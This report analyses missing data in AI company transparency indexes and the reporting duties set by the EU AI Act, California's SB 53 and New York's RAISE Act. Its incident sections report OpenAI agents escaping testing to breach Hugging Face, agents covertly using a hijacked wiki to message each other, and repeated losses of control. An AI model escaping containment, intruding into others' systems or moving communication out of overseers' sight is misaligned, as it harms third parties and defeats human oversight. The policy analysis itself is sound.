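Unrelated leaks can show whether staff are willing to talk. If employees often leak launch dates and pay disputes but never safety problems, general fear of talking is a poor explanation for the absence of safety leaks. Confidentiality agreements and the number of internal reports per 1,000 employees would also help in interpreting that absence. A company that listens to its staff may have many internal reports but few leaks, because it fixes problems before anyone goes to a journalist. A company that frightens its staff would be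 expected to have few of either.

Press attention is the easiest of the three to measure. A researcher could count the reporters who regularly cover each company, in all the relevant languages, and compare how much coverage the companies get when their chatbots fail publicly in similar ways.

The Future of Life Institute found no public record of whistleblower cases, disputes over confidentiality agreements or leaks of internal information at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Good conduct alone would not normally prevent every kind of leak, so small staffs, silence or lack of attention probably explain part of this. The record may also be incomplete, since Mistral's chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that a customer's employee had leaked an old version of a Mistral model.

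## Statistical methods for correcting missing answers

When companies refuse to answer, researchers can still partly infer what the full set of answers would have been. Some methods require almost no assumptions about the missing companies but produce a wide range of possible values. Others produce a single figure but depend on assumptions that nobody can test.

In the 2025 Stanford index, for example, 13 of the 23 companies asked received scores. The seven reports written by companies earned 379 points in total, and the six that the researchers wrote from public documents earned 150. The published average of 41 covers only these 13 companies, so a correction would have to estimate the average for all 23.

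### The highest and lowest possible average

The formula for non-response error requires the average for the companies that didn't answer, which is the only input outsiders lack. In *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, Horowitz and Manski (1995) instead fill in the lowest and then the highest value that each missing answer could have. The two resulting estimates are called bounds.

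An index score can't be below zero or above 100. Suppose the researchers had only the seven company-written reports. If the other 16 companies all deserved zero, the average for all 23 would be 379/23, or 16.5. If they all deserved 100, it would be (379 + 1,600)/23, or 86.0. More information or stronger assumptions narrow the range:

| What the researcher uses | Lowest average | Highest average |
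|---|---|---|
| The seven company-written reports | 16.5 | 86.0 |
| Also the six scores from public documents | 23.0 | 66.5 |
| Also assumes the ten unscored companies average no more than the 13 scored ones | 23.0 | 40.7 |
| Instead assumes each of the ten falls within the range of those six, 14 to 46 | 29.1 | 43.0 |
| Instead assumes the ten average the same as those six, 25 | 33.9 | 33.9 |

In the second row, the researchers cut the width of the range from 70 points to 43 by searching public documents for six companies. The narrowing in later rows comes from assumptions rather than more evidence.

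The third row fits the theory that companies with poor answers stay silent, but it may be wrong. Microsoft and Stability AI are among the ten, and both scored near the average when they sent reports a year earlier, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024). The last row gives a single figure of about 34, but the researchers picked those six companies for their importance, so Adobe and Nvidia may not be as open as DeepSeek or xAI.

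Facts about the whole group can also tighten bounds, as Tudball, Hughes and colleagues (2019) show for medical studies with non-random participation. All 13 scored companies published a change log and terms of use, and none disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. If the same is true of the other ten, each of them would score between 2 and 99, and the bounds on the average score of all 23 companies would narrow only slightly, from 23.0–66.5 to 23.9–66.0.

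Surveying more companies doesn't reduce the uncertainty from missing answers if the same share of them refuse. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls*, point out that for a yes-or-no question, the bounds on the share answering yes are as wide as the share of people who don't respond, however large the sample. They apply this to a 2024 New York Times poll that reached 1,532 voters after calling more than 113,000, a response rate of about 1.4 percent. Among those who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4 percent preferred Donald Trump. The poll's stated margin of error was 2.8 points, but with no assumptions about the people who didn't respond, Trump's share could have been anywhere from 1 to 99 percent.

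That result is correct but too pessimistic as a guide to polling, because election polls usually come within several points of the outcome. Pollsters know a lot about how different groups vote, and they can check their methods against every election. Bounds don't use this knowledge. Statisticians used bounds in the 1950s to examine Alfred Kinsey's survey of sexual behaviour, but the approach then fell out of favour for decades, partly because the ranges were often too wide to be useful. Researchers who study AI companies have less reason to dismiss bounds, because they have no equivalent of an election result to show how the companies that didn't respond would have answered.

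The bounds also depend on what the researcher is trying to estimate. Scores from public documents may understate what companies would have revealed in their own reports. If the researcher wants the average score that 23 company-written reports would have earned, the six public scores can raise the lower bound to 23.0, but the upper bound returns to 86.0.

Reporting added 14.2 points to participants' average score in 2024. If it had done the same for the 16 companies without their own reports, the estimate of 34 would become about 44. This adjustment is rough because the 14.2 comes from companies that agreed to take part and from an older set of questions. Anthropic and DeepSeek had also commented on their drafts already, so they may have had less to add.

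### Weighting by the chance of responding

Pollsters usually correct for non-response by weighting the answers they receive. Each respondent's weight is one divided by the probability that someone like them responds. If half of large companies answer and a quarter of small ones do, each large respondent counts as two companies and each small one as four. Weighting cannot correct for a group in which nobody responded.

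The Stanford index has such a group. Of the 22 companies that Wan and colleagues name, 11 had sent a report in 2024 and 11 had not:

| | Asked in 2025 | Sent a report | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent a report in 2024 | 11 | 7 | 1.57 |
| Did not send one in 2024 | 11 | 0 | none exists |

An analyst can count each of the seven respondents as 1.57 companies to represent the 11 that had reported before. Because all seven get the same weight, their average stays at 54. The corrected figure would describe only those 11 companies, and no respondent can represent xAI, Apple or Alibaba.

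The figure of 54 is probably too high even for those 11 developers. Four of them sent no report in 2025, and two of those four, Anthropic and Mistral, scored 46 and 18 based on public documents. Their average is 32, and adding the 14.2 points that reporting might have gained them raises it only to about 46.

Grouping companies by business model works better, at least for the 13 with scores. Wan and colleagues sort them by whether they sell mainly to businesses, mainly to consumers, or to both. All four business sellers sent reports, as did one of the two consumer companies and two of the seven that sell to both. Weighting the scores of these seven reporting companies so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the 13 lowers their average from 54.1 to 46.2, more than half of the way to the actual average of 40.7 for all 13.

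But Google and OpenAI now have to represent seven companies, including Anthropic and xAI, so a ten-point change in Google's score would move the weighted average by almost three points. An analyst who has already seen the scores could also try several groupings and keep the one that gives the answer they want.

Weights can make an estimate worse. Horowitz and Manski use an American survey that tried to follow 6,812 young people, of whom 5,556 reported in 1991 whether they had a job. Of those, 78.0 percent did. The survey's weights raised the estimate to 79.6 percent, which would be right only if 86.7 percent of the missing people were employed. Other economists had found that people who dropped out were less likely to have jobs than people who stayed. (The survey designed its weights for a larger sample, but researchers often used them this way.)

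Instead of weighting, an analyst can use imputation, filling in each missing answer with a guess based on similar respondents. Alibaba and DeepSeek received the same result on 88 of the 100 Stanford indicators, so an analyst might give their average score of 29 to the three unscored Chinese companies, Zhipu AI, 01.AI and Baidu. The range of possible averages for all 23 companies would then narrow to between 26.8 and 57.2. Imputation always produces a possible average, which Horowitz and Manski show is not true of every weighting scheme, but the imputed values can still be wrong. For example, Zhipu AI answered all three of the Future of Life Institute's surveys, while Alibaba and DeepSeek answered none of those they received, so Zhipu AI may be more open than either.

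### Heckman's model of who responds

Weighting and the usual kinds of imputation fail when people don't answer for reasons the researcher can't observe. The economist James Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1979) presents a method for this case and applies it to women's work. Economists could see wages only for women who had jobs, and women who would have earned little may have been more likely to stay at home.

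The model has two equations. For a transparency index, they might look like this:

willingness to respond = *a* + *b* × known traits + *c* × outreach + *u*

score = *d* + *e* × known traits + *v*

A company responds if its willingness is above zero. The known traits could be its size and business model, and outreach could be the number of reminders it received. The terms *u* and *v* stand for everything the researcher can't see, such as the chief executive's attitude. If *u* and *v* tend to be high together, companies that are unexpectedly willing to respond also tend to be unexpectedly transparent. The correlation between *u* and *v*, ρ, is zero if there is no link and one if the link is perfect.

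Given this correlation, the model can calculate how much respondents' scores overstate those of similar companies in general:

overstatement = ρ × σ × λ

Here σ is the typical size of the unexplained differences in scores. The last term, λ, is larger the less likely a company was to respond. The 2025 response rate of 30 percent gives a λ of about 1.15. If σ is 20 points and ρ is 0.5, respondents score 11.5 points too high on average, and the correction lowers the seven reports' average from 54 to about 43. With a response rate of 90 percent, λ would be only about 0.2 and the correction two points.

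ρ is hard to estimate reliably because researchers need a factor that affects whether a company responds but has no other connection to its score. Outreach could be such a factor, but only if researchers assigned it at random, for example by sending two reminders to some companies and five to others. If the extra reminders brought in companies with lower scores, that would be evidence that reluctant companies are less transparent. Staff numbers wouldn't work, since a large policy team may make it easier for a company both to fill in a form and to write good policies.

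Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested what happens with and without such a factor. Howe simulated 2,000 cases in which unobserved causes strongly affected both the outcome and whether anyone saw it, then checked predictions for the kinds of case that were rarely observed. Each method gave a range that should have contained the true value 90 percent of the time:

| Method | How often the range contained the true value |
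|---|---|
| No correction | 64% |
| Weighting with the exact chance of being observed | 43% |
| Heckman's two-step method, with a factor that affects only selection | 89% |
| Heckman's two-step method, without one | 40% |

Weighting did worse than no correction even though Howe used perfect information about who would respond. Cases that are observed despite being unlikely to be are often unusual, and weighting gives them more influence. Similarly, a secretive company that does send a report may be the most open of its kind and unrepresentative of the rest.

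Howe also tried the model on real published AI benchmark results, where researchers had chosen which tests to report, but no suitable factor was available. In eight of 13 attempts, the estimated correlation reached its limit of plus or minus one, a sign that the method had failed. Some of the other estimates had opposite signs. Howe suggests that conference page limits or the tests' release dates might serve as the missing factor.

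Small sample size is a further problem for a transparency index. The simple version above, with one known trait, has seven quantities to estimate (five in the equations, plus σ and ρ), and the researchers have only seven company-written scores. Even if they treat the six public-record scores as equivalent, they have only 13, and one company like IBM could determine the result. If the trait is past participation, the estimate of its effect never settles on a value, because no company without a 2024 report sent one in 2025, so a larger effect always fits the data better.

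### How different the missing companies would have to be

Researchers use sensitivity analysis to work out what the missing answers would have to look like to overturn a conclusion. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) uses the term "breakdown point" for how far an assumption can fail before a conclusion no longer holds. Readers can then decide whether a failure that large is plausible.

Missing answers can make a percentage uncertain while leaving a broader conclusion likely. In a 1993 survey at the University of Edinburgh, 37.6 percent of the 6,136 students asked whether they had ever had sex declined to answer. Of the rest, 73.2 percent said yes. *Sensitivity analysis for incomplete data via unmeasured confounding* (2023) concludes that this percentage is sensitive to how the students who declined differ from those who answered. Without assumptions about those who declined, the true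 share could be anywhere from 46 to 83 percent. But most students had had sex unless fewer than about 12 percent of those who declined had, which seems unlikely.

Three claims about the Stanford index also differ in how well they hold up:

| Claim | Scored companies | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The average company earns fewer than half the points | 41 of 100 | The ten unscored companies average over 62 |
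| The average fell from 2024 to 2025 | 58 to 41 | The ten average over 80 |
| American companies score higher than others | 43 against 35.5 | The missing foreign companies average 39 and the missing American ones 25 |

The first claim looks fairly safe as a description of the public record, since only IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs scored above 62, and the best of the six companies scored from public documents got 46. It is less safe as a claim about what companies would reveal if they all wrote reports. If the six would each have gained 14.2 points, the ten would need to average only about 54, the same as the seven companies with their own reports, to bring the overall figure to half.

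The second claim assumes that the five companies that refused in 2024 were like the 14 that took part. If those five had all scored zero, the 2024 average would have been 43, and the ten companies missing in 2025 would need to average only 45 to prevent a fall. That is still higher than the average of the companies scored that year, so missing answers alone are unlikely to explain the drop.

The third claim is fragile. Four of the nine named companies without scores are American, and five are from China, Canada and Britain. A 14-point difference between two such small groups would be unremarkable in an index where scores run from 14 to 95. (The tenth company is unnamed, so nobody can assign it to either group.)

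*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) applies the same approach to rankings of AI models. Outsiders usually don't know how many versions a developer tested privately before choosing one to submit, so Yang and Chen calculate the largest number for which a published lead would still hold.

Picking the best of several model versions inflates a score more when the versions are less alike. Ten very different versions give a developer ten chances at a lucky score, but ten that give the same answers amount to only one chance. In the scenarios studied, picking the best of 27 related versions inflates a score about as much as picking the best of 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

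Yang and Chen checked 394 leads on one public ranking, each between a model and the next one down. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if the developer had tested only one version. One of the three remaining leads would lose its statistical support if the developer had tested as few as three versions. Hidden selection can matter a great deal for close contests like this one, but chance alone makes the order of most neighbouring models on that ranking unreliable.

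### Late answers and unpublished studies

Researchers sometimes treat people who answer only after several requests as a guide to those who never answer. If early respondents score higher than late ones, non-respondents may score lower still. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) uses data from repeated calls to build a formal correction for voter surveys. The correction assumes that the link between a person's answer and their reluctance to respond is the same on each call. In simulations where the link changed between calls, the estimates were too high or too low, depending on the direction of the change.

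The Stanford scores fit this pattern, since companies that cooperated more scored higher. But part of the difference may come from private information that only cooperating companies could add.

Meta is perhaps the clearest example of a reluctant respondent, since it answered only the third of the Future of Life Institute's surveys. It scored 1.32 that year, between the average of 1.96 for the other four respondents and 0.58 for the four non-respondents. Z.ai is a counterexample, since it answered every time but scored only 0.88.

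A company may also reply late simply because it was busy. The Stanford team gave companies four weeks to prepare a report and up to two more weeks on request. A company might need the extension because its lawyers were thorough. A company with a policy of refusing all questionnaires may have little in common with one that replies late. Outsiders can use this method only if they know when each company replied and how many reminders it got. This information is easy to publish.

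Medical researchers have developed tests for a related problem, in which studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A funnel plot shows each study's result against the study's size. Results from small studies vary more by chance, so they should be spread more widely, but still evenly, around those of the large ones. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one side of the plot looks empty.

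This method needs at least ten or so studies of the same question. A table of company scores doesn't qualify, because each score measures a different company. Ten outside tests of one model might qualify if they all addressed the same question. Even then, small studies can differ from large ones for reasons other than missing results, such as harder test questions.

In 1979, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed another test, the "file-drawer number", which Yang and Chen cite as an inspiration. It is the number of unpublished studies finding no effect that would make a combined result unconvincing. If ten studies each find a weak effect, 1.5 standard errors above zero, their combined result is convincing, and it would take 74 unpublished studies averaging zero to change that.

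However, hidden studies may well point the other way, since researchers tend to hide disappointing results. If the hidden studies average half a standard error below zero, 14 are enough. A company could easily have 14 unpublished safety tests, so a large file-drawer number is weak reassurance. Medicine sometimes has a better check because regulators hold records of trials that companies never published, as researchers found with antidepressants.

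### Designing studies with fewer gaps

No statistical method can recover what companies that didn't respond would have answered, so researchers gain more by planning for refusals before they contact companies than by correcting for missing answers afterward.

The easiest step is to publish the invitation list and who refused. Wan and colleagues name 22 of the 23 companies they contacted, and the Future of Life Institute publishes which companies answered its survey. Field and colleagues couldn't reasonably name the researchers who turned down an interview, but they did report that they invited 182. Readers can calculate bounds from such a count. METR let companies withdraw silently from its study of AI agents, which may have encouraged some to join. It could still have published how many companies started without naming those that left, although readers might guess which ones they were because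 there are so few frontier developers.

Researchers can also use public documents to score companies that refuse to answer. The Future of Life Institute does this for every company on its list, and Wan and colleagues did it for six. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to assess how 13 developers document their models' effects, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). If the Stanford team had scored the remaining ten companies the same way, the average score from public documents would have been a single number instead of a range 43 points wide.

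AI agents are making it easier to search for missing answers. The Stanford team's agent was especially good at finding scattered facts about how people use a model, but it rarely added anything on training data and computing power, where the answers tend to be deep inside long technical documents. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and searched for information about Anthropic, among other companies, which is a reason to check its work with a second model.

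Fixing the questions in advance keeps researchers from adjusting them to suit the answers they get. The Stanford team wrote its 2025 indicators between January and March, sent them to outside reviewers, and contacted companies in late April. But it based some changes to the questions, such as asking only about the five largest data sources, partly on conversations with companies during earlier editions. These changes made the questions more practical, but companies that had taken part had more chance to shape them than companies that had refused. A team could reduce this influence by keeping a core of questions the same each year, which the Stanford team did in 2024 but mostly did not do in 2025.

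Researchers can estimate how many answers several independent sources all missed, with a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose a human search and an AI search both find the answers to 30 questions about a company, the human alone finds eight more, and the AI alone finds 13. The human found 30 of the AI's 43 answers, or about 70 percent. If the human also found 70 percent of the answers that the AI missed, then the AI missed about 11.5 answers. The human found eight of these, so both searches missed roughly three or four. The estimate will be too low if both searches looked in the same places, so a survey of former employees would be a better second source than another search of the company's website.

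Random selection would probably improve the Stanford index most. Of the 16 companies without reports, the researchers chose six for their importance. If they had drawn six at random and found the same scores, they could have estimated the average public-record score of all 16 and put the overall figure at about 34, give or take seven points. This range is much narrower than 23.0 to 66.5 and would have taken the same amount of work. A purely random draw might have left out Anthropic or DeepSeek, which many readers care about most, but the team could score a few essential companies regardless and choose the rest at random.

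Random audits can also check whether companies' answers are true. If a company gives five false answers out of 100 and an auditor checks 20 at random, the auditor has a 68 percent chance of finding at least one. The company doesn't know which answers the auditor will check, so it has a reason to be careful with all of them. Wan and colleagues had two people score every indicator, which catches scoring mistakes, but their methods don't include a random audit of the companies' claims. Such an audit would need access to internal records, and a company that sends a voluntary report can refuse to give that access.

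## Reporting laws for AI developers and the choices they leave to companies

Companies can legally ignore a researcher's questionnaire, but the European Union, California and New York have adopted laws that penalize frontier developers for failing to report required information. Companies still make many decisions that affect the evidence, such as which tests to run and whether an accident is serious enough to report.

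### What the laws require

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Every provider must publish a summary of its training data, and most must keep technical documents ready for inspection. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the law presumes that the model could cause large-scale harm. Its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, guard it against theft and report serious incidents.

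Providers can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, they are expected to send a safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign still have the same legal duties. Euronews (2026) reports that leading Western developers have signed, with the notable exception of Meta, which therefore has to show compliance some other way.

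The AI Office couldn't punish anyone for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The highest fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is more. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The EU has postponed some of the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, but not the rules described here.

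California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

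New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, because the draft imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, signed in March 2026, is close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that it uses the same revenue threshold and caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, a tenth of what the draft allowed. New York has a stricter reporting deadline than California, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident. The act also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules, according to *New York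 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The federal government has tried to discourage state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge those that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't override a state law, which would take Congress or a court. In October 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*, from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, compared the laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois.

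China requires any company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion to assess the service's security and file documents with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The assessment focuses on the text the service generates, including political content.

| Law | Who has to report | What goes to the government | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documents on request, serious incidents and, under the Code, frameworks and model reports | Training data summary, and some summaries of safety documents |
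| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Critical safety incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | Framework, a report with each new model, and anonymous incident totals from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Disclosure statements and incidents | Framework and other risk documents |
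| China's filing rules | Public services that could influence opinion | Security assessment and details of the algorithm | Names of registered services |
| US securities law | Companies that sell shares to the public | The same filings that investors see, apart from approved redactions | Accounts, business risks and major events |

The last row has applied to Anthropic since it prepared for its stock market listing in November 2026. A company that sells shares to the public must describe the main risks to its business, and investors can sue if it misstates or leaves out something important. Companies therefore protect themselves by listing every danger their lawyers can think of, so a filing may warn accurately about nearly everything and still give readers little idea of which dangers are likely. Anthropic's warning that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny was useful to investors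 but does not describe the conduct that regulators might scrutinise.

Securities law also defines importance from an investor's point of view. A failed safety test that alarmed researchers might be too minor to affect the share price of a company Anthropic's size. Listed companies must quickly disclose an important cyberattack on their own systems, but that rule might not cover a model that breaks into someone else's systems.

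### Developers that the thresholds leave out

The amount of computing used in training is a rough guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model, released in December 2024, for outsiders to estimate the figure. A common rule multiplies six by the number of parameters in use (37 billion) and the number of tokens in the training data (14.8 trillion):

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

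That is a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of California's, although V3 competed with leading models when it came out. The European Commission can add a model below its threshold to the systemic-risk group if the model is capable enough. SB 53 has no similar procedure, so California's lawmakers would have to change the law's definition to cover such a model.

A revenue threshold excludes a different set of companies. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, said at its launch in 2024 that it would not release any product before superintelligence. A company with that plan could stay below $500 million in revenue however powerful its models became. Under California's law, it would still have to report critical incidents if it passed the computing threshold, but it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework.

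Legislators left these gaps on purpose. The law's findings, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* in the AGORA database of AI legislation, leave smaller developers and those behind the frontier to later laws. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praises that restraint in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, though it thinks the definition of a frontier model could be better. A small company has few staff to spare for reports, and a model well behind the frontier usually adds little danger. Because of the exemption, the reports are misleading if someone treats them as a sample of all developers.

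A law's reach also depends on where a company operates. The AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, but a company can stay out of that market. Meta's Llama 4 licence, for instance, withholds the right to use the multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU. California can't easily enforce a fine against a Chinese developer with no office or assets in the state, even if thousands of Californians download its model.

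Where the laws apply, though, regulators can back their requests with possible fines, which researchers running voluntary surveys can't do. In August 2026, the Commission wrote to more than 30 AI companies about copyright. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it picked developers that had not published the training data summary or had not answered its informal questions. The Commission could send companies that ignored its first request a second one that carried a possible fine. The Stanford team had no such power over the 16 companies that sent it no report.

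### Who decides what counts as an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from testing and broke into Hugging Face, which was the first to disclose the breach. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced an attack by an autonomous AI system without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models the following week.

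California's reporting law did not apply. The state said that the breach fell short of SB 53's threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
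- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

The first three types of incident require actual harm. According to a California Assembly analysis, late changes to the bill narrowed incidents to those involving actual harm and lowered the maximum fine. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

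Defining an incident by injury makes the reports nearly useless for comparing developers. Suppose one loss of control in a thousand injures someone. A company with 80 such losses a year, about the number California alleges for OpenAI during testing, would report an incident roughly once in 12 years, and a company with eight would report one in 125 years. In any given year, both would most likely report nothing. California's figure for OpenAI came from its investigation, not from an incident report.

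After the breach, OpenAI asked that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI may have learned from the accident. It also had a commercial reason to want a broader law, because it was already facing questions about its own incidents and a broader reporting duty would make rivals reveal theirs. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs."

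The EU's AI Act leaves it unclear when a developer's reporting duties begin. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach therefore probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it never released. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, notes that a second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. The Act also requires providers of the most powerful models to assess risks from "development," which is hard to reconcile with a complete exemption for work before release.

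Public accounts differ even on how the EU learned of the breach. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to 高. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both could be true if the notification came after the post.

In a second case, OpenAI agents took over an abandoned German-language wiki in spring 2026 and used it for two months to pass messages to each other, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this. OpenAI filed an incident report with the European Commission, but a Commission spokesperson wouldn't say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Code of Practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights,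 property or the environment. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so it isn't clear that either deadline applied.

The wiki case also shows that, however the law defines an incident, a company can report only what it has noticed. A developer with good monitoring will therefore report more incidents than an equally accident-prone one with poor monitoring. A regulator that treated fewer reports as a sign of safety would reward the company with poor monitoring.

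### Company-written tests and permitted redactions

Under SB 53, each large developer describes in its framework how it measures catastrophic risk, and the state can hold it to that description. The law sets no test that a model must pass. This gives companies some reason to write vague frameworks, because a company that promises a specific test before every release breaks the law if it skips one, while a company that promises only to "consider appropriate evaluations" is much less likely to break the law.

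The EU Code goes further by specifying which kinds of risk a provider must examine and generally asking for independent outside evaluators. But a provider can do without them if it shows that its model is similar to one already found safe enough, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The provider also chooses its evaluators, so the rule doesn't guarantee a demanding evaluation.

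Incident reports can be very short. In California, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), a report must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short and plain description of it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The report doesn't have to include the number of similar events the company decided not to report.

California's law improves on voluntary publication by regulating redactions. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing, and an investigator can later check whether the stated reason was honest. The developer still makes the initial decision about what to remove, and "trade secret" can cover a great deal in a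 young industry where most methods are secret.

Staff could tell the authorities when a published report leaves out something important. However, late amendments to SB 53 limited its new whistleblower protections to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). An engineer on another team who notices a skipped test would have to rely on older, more general whistleblower laws. The EU's AI Office has also opened a confidential reporting channel.

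Independent audits would be a more systematic check, but SB 53 doesn't require them. Illinois may have gone further. Huxiu's legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) describes yearly third-party audits as one way state laws indirectly apply to models still in training, and adds that the Illinois law mentions development as well as deployment.

### What only the regulator sees

Much of the new evidence won't reach the public, because the California Legislature exempted critical incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, and employees' reports from the state's public records law. Outsiders know least about internal use, and large developers submit summaries of those assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

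The Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, it will also publish anonymized, aggregated information about incidents each year.

An anonymous incident total is a poor basis for judging an industry with so few companies. If the state announced five incidents, readers couldn't tell whether five developers had one each or one developer had all five. They also wouldn't know how many developers had to report, how many models those developers ran, or how many events fell just below the threshold. The state could publish these counts without naming anyone. Publishing anonymous incident counts for each company would be riskier because readers could often guess which company was which.

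The EU publishes even less about individual cases. Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, wouldn't tell Euractiv which developers had received the EU's questions about protection against theft, how much access outside evaluators get, and how companies monitor released models. The answers would fill some of the largest gaps in the public record, but the Act requires the AI Office to protect confidential information.

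Private reports still help if the regulator acts on them. It can order a company to make changes, or notice that three developers have had the same accident. A regulator that sees every developer's evidence can also check whether the public part is representative, which no outsider can do. But this check doesn't help readers of a company's model report unless the regulator tells them what it found.

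### Early evidence from the Code and the first requests

By December 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the Stanford index had signed the whole Code of Practice, xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and five had signed none of it. Signatories scored 11.2 points higher on average, but Wan and colleagues do not attribute this difference to the Code.

They are right to be cautious. The figure of 11.2 counts xAI as a signatory, and one company has a large effect on it:

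| Comparison | Signatories' average | Others' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI counted as a signatory | 45.0 | 33.8 | 11.2 |
| xAI counted among the others | 49.4 | 30.5 | 18.9 |
| xAI counted as a signatory, IBM left out | 37.9 | 33.8 | 4.1 |

Companies chose whether to sign the Code, so the more open ones may have been more willing to sign. Most of the difference comes from indicators on how people use a model, such as usage policies, rather than from the risk assessments at the centre of the Code's safety chapter. The Commission also couldn't yet fine anyone when the researchers collected their data.

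Safety frameworks have become more detailed as legal deadlines approached. Meta, for example, published a more detailed one between the last two editions of the AI Safety Index, the period in which SB 53 took effect. The law may have prompted the change, but Meta was also under pressure from critics, and a more detailed framework does not prove that the company follows it.

The training data summaries are the clearest evidence that penalties matter. The AI Act had required them for new models since August 2025, but without enforcement the results were much like those of a voluntary survey. A year later, many developers had published only sketchy summaries or none, according to Euractiv.

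The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, describes the approach before then as very cooperative. Developers of the most powerful models got additional questions. Companies that don't answer a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

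OpenAI and Anthropic had given the Commission documents voluntarily after the summer's hacking incidents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. This is a rare direct comparison between what companies choose to reveal and what a regulator thinks it needs. The requests don't show that either company was hiding something, because the AI Office may have wanted details that nobody had asked for before.

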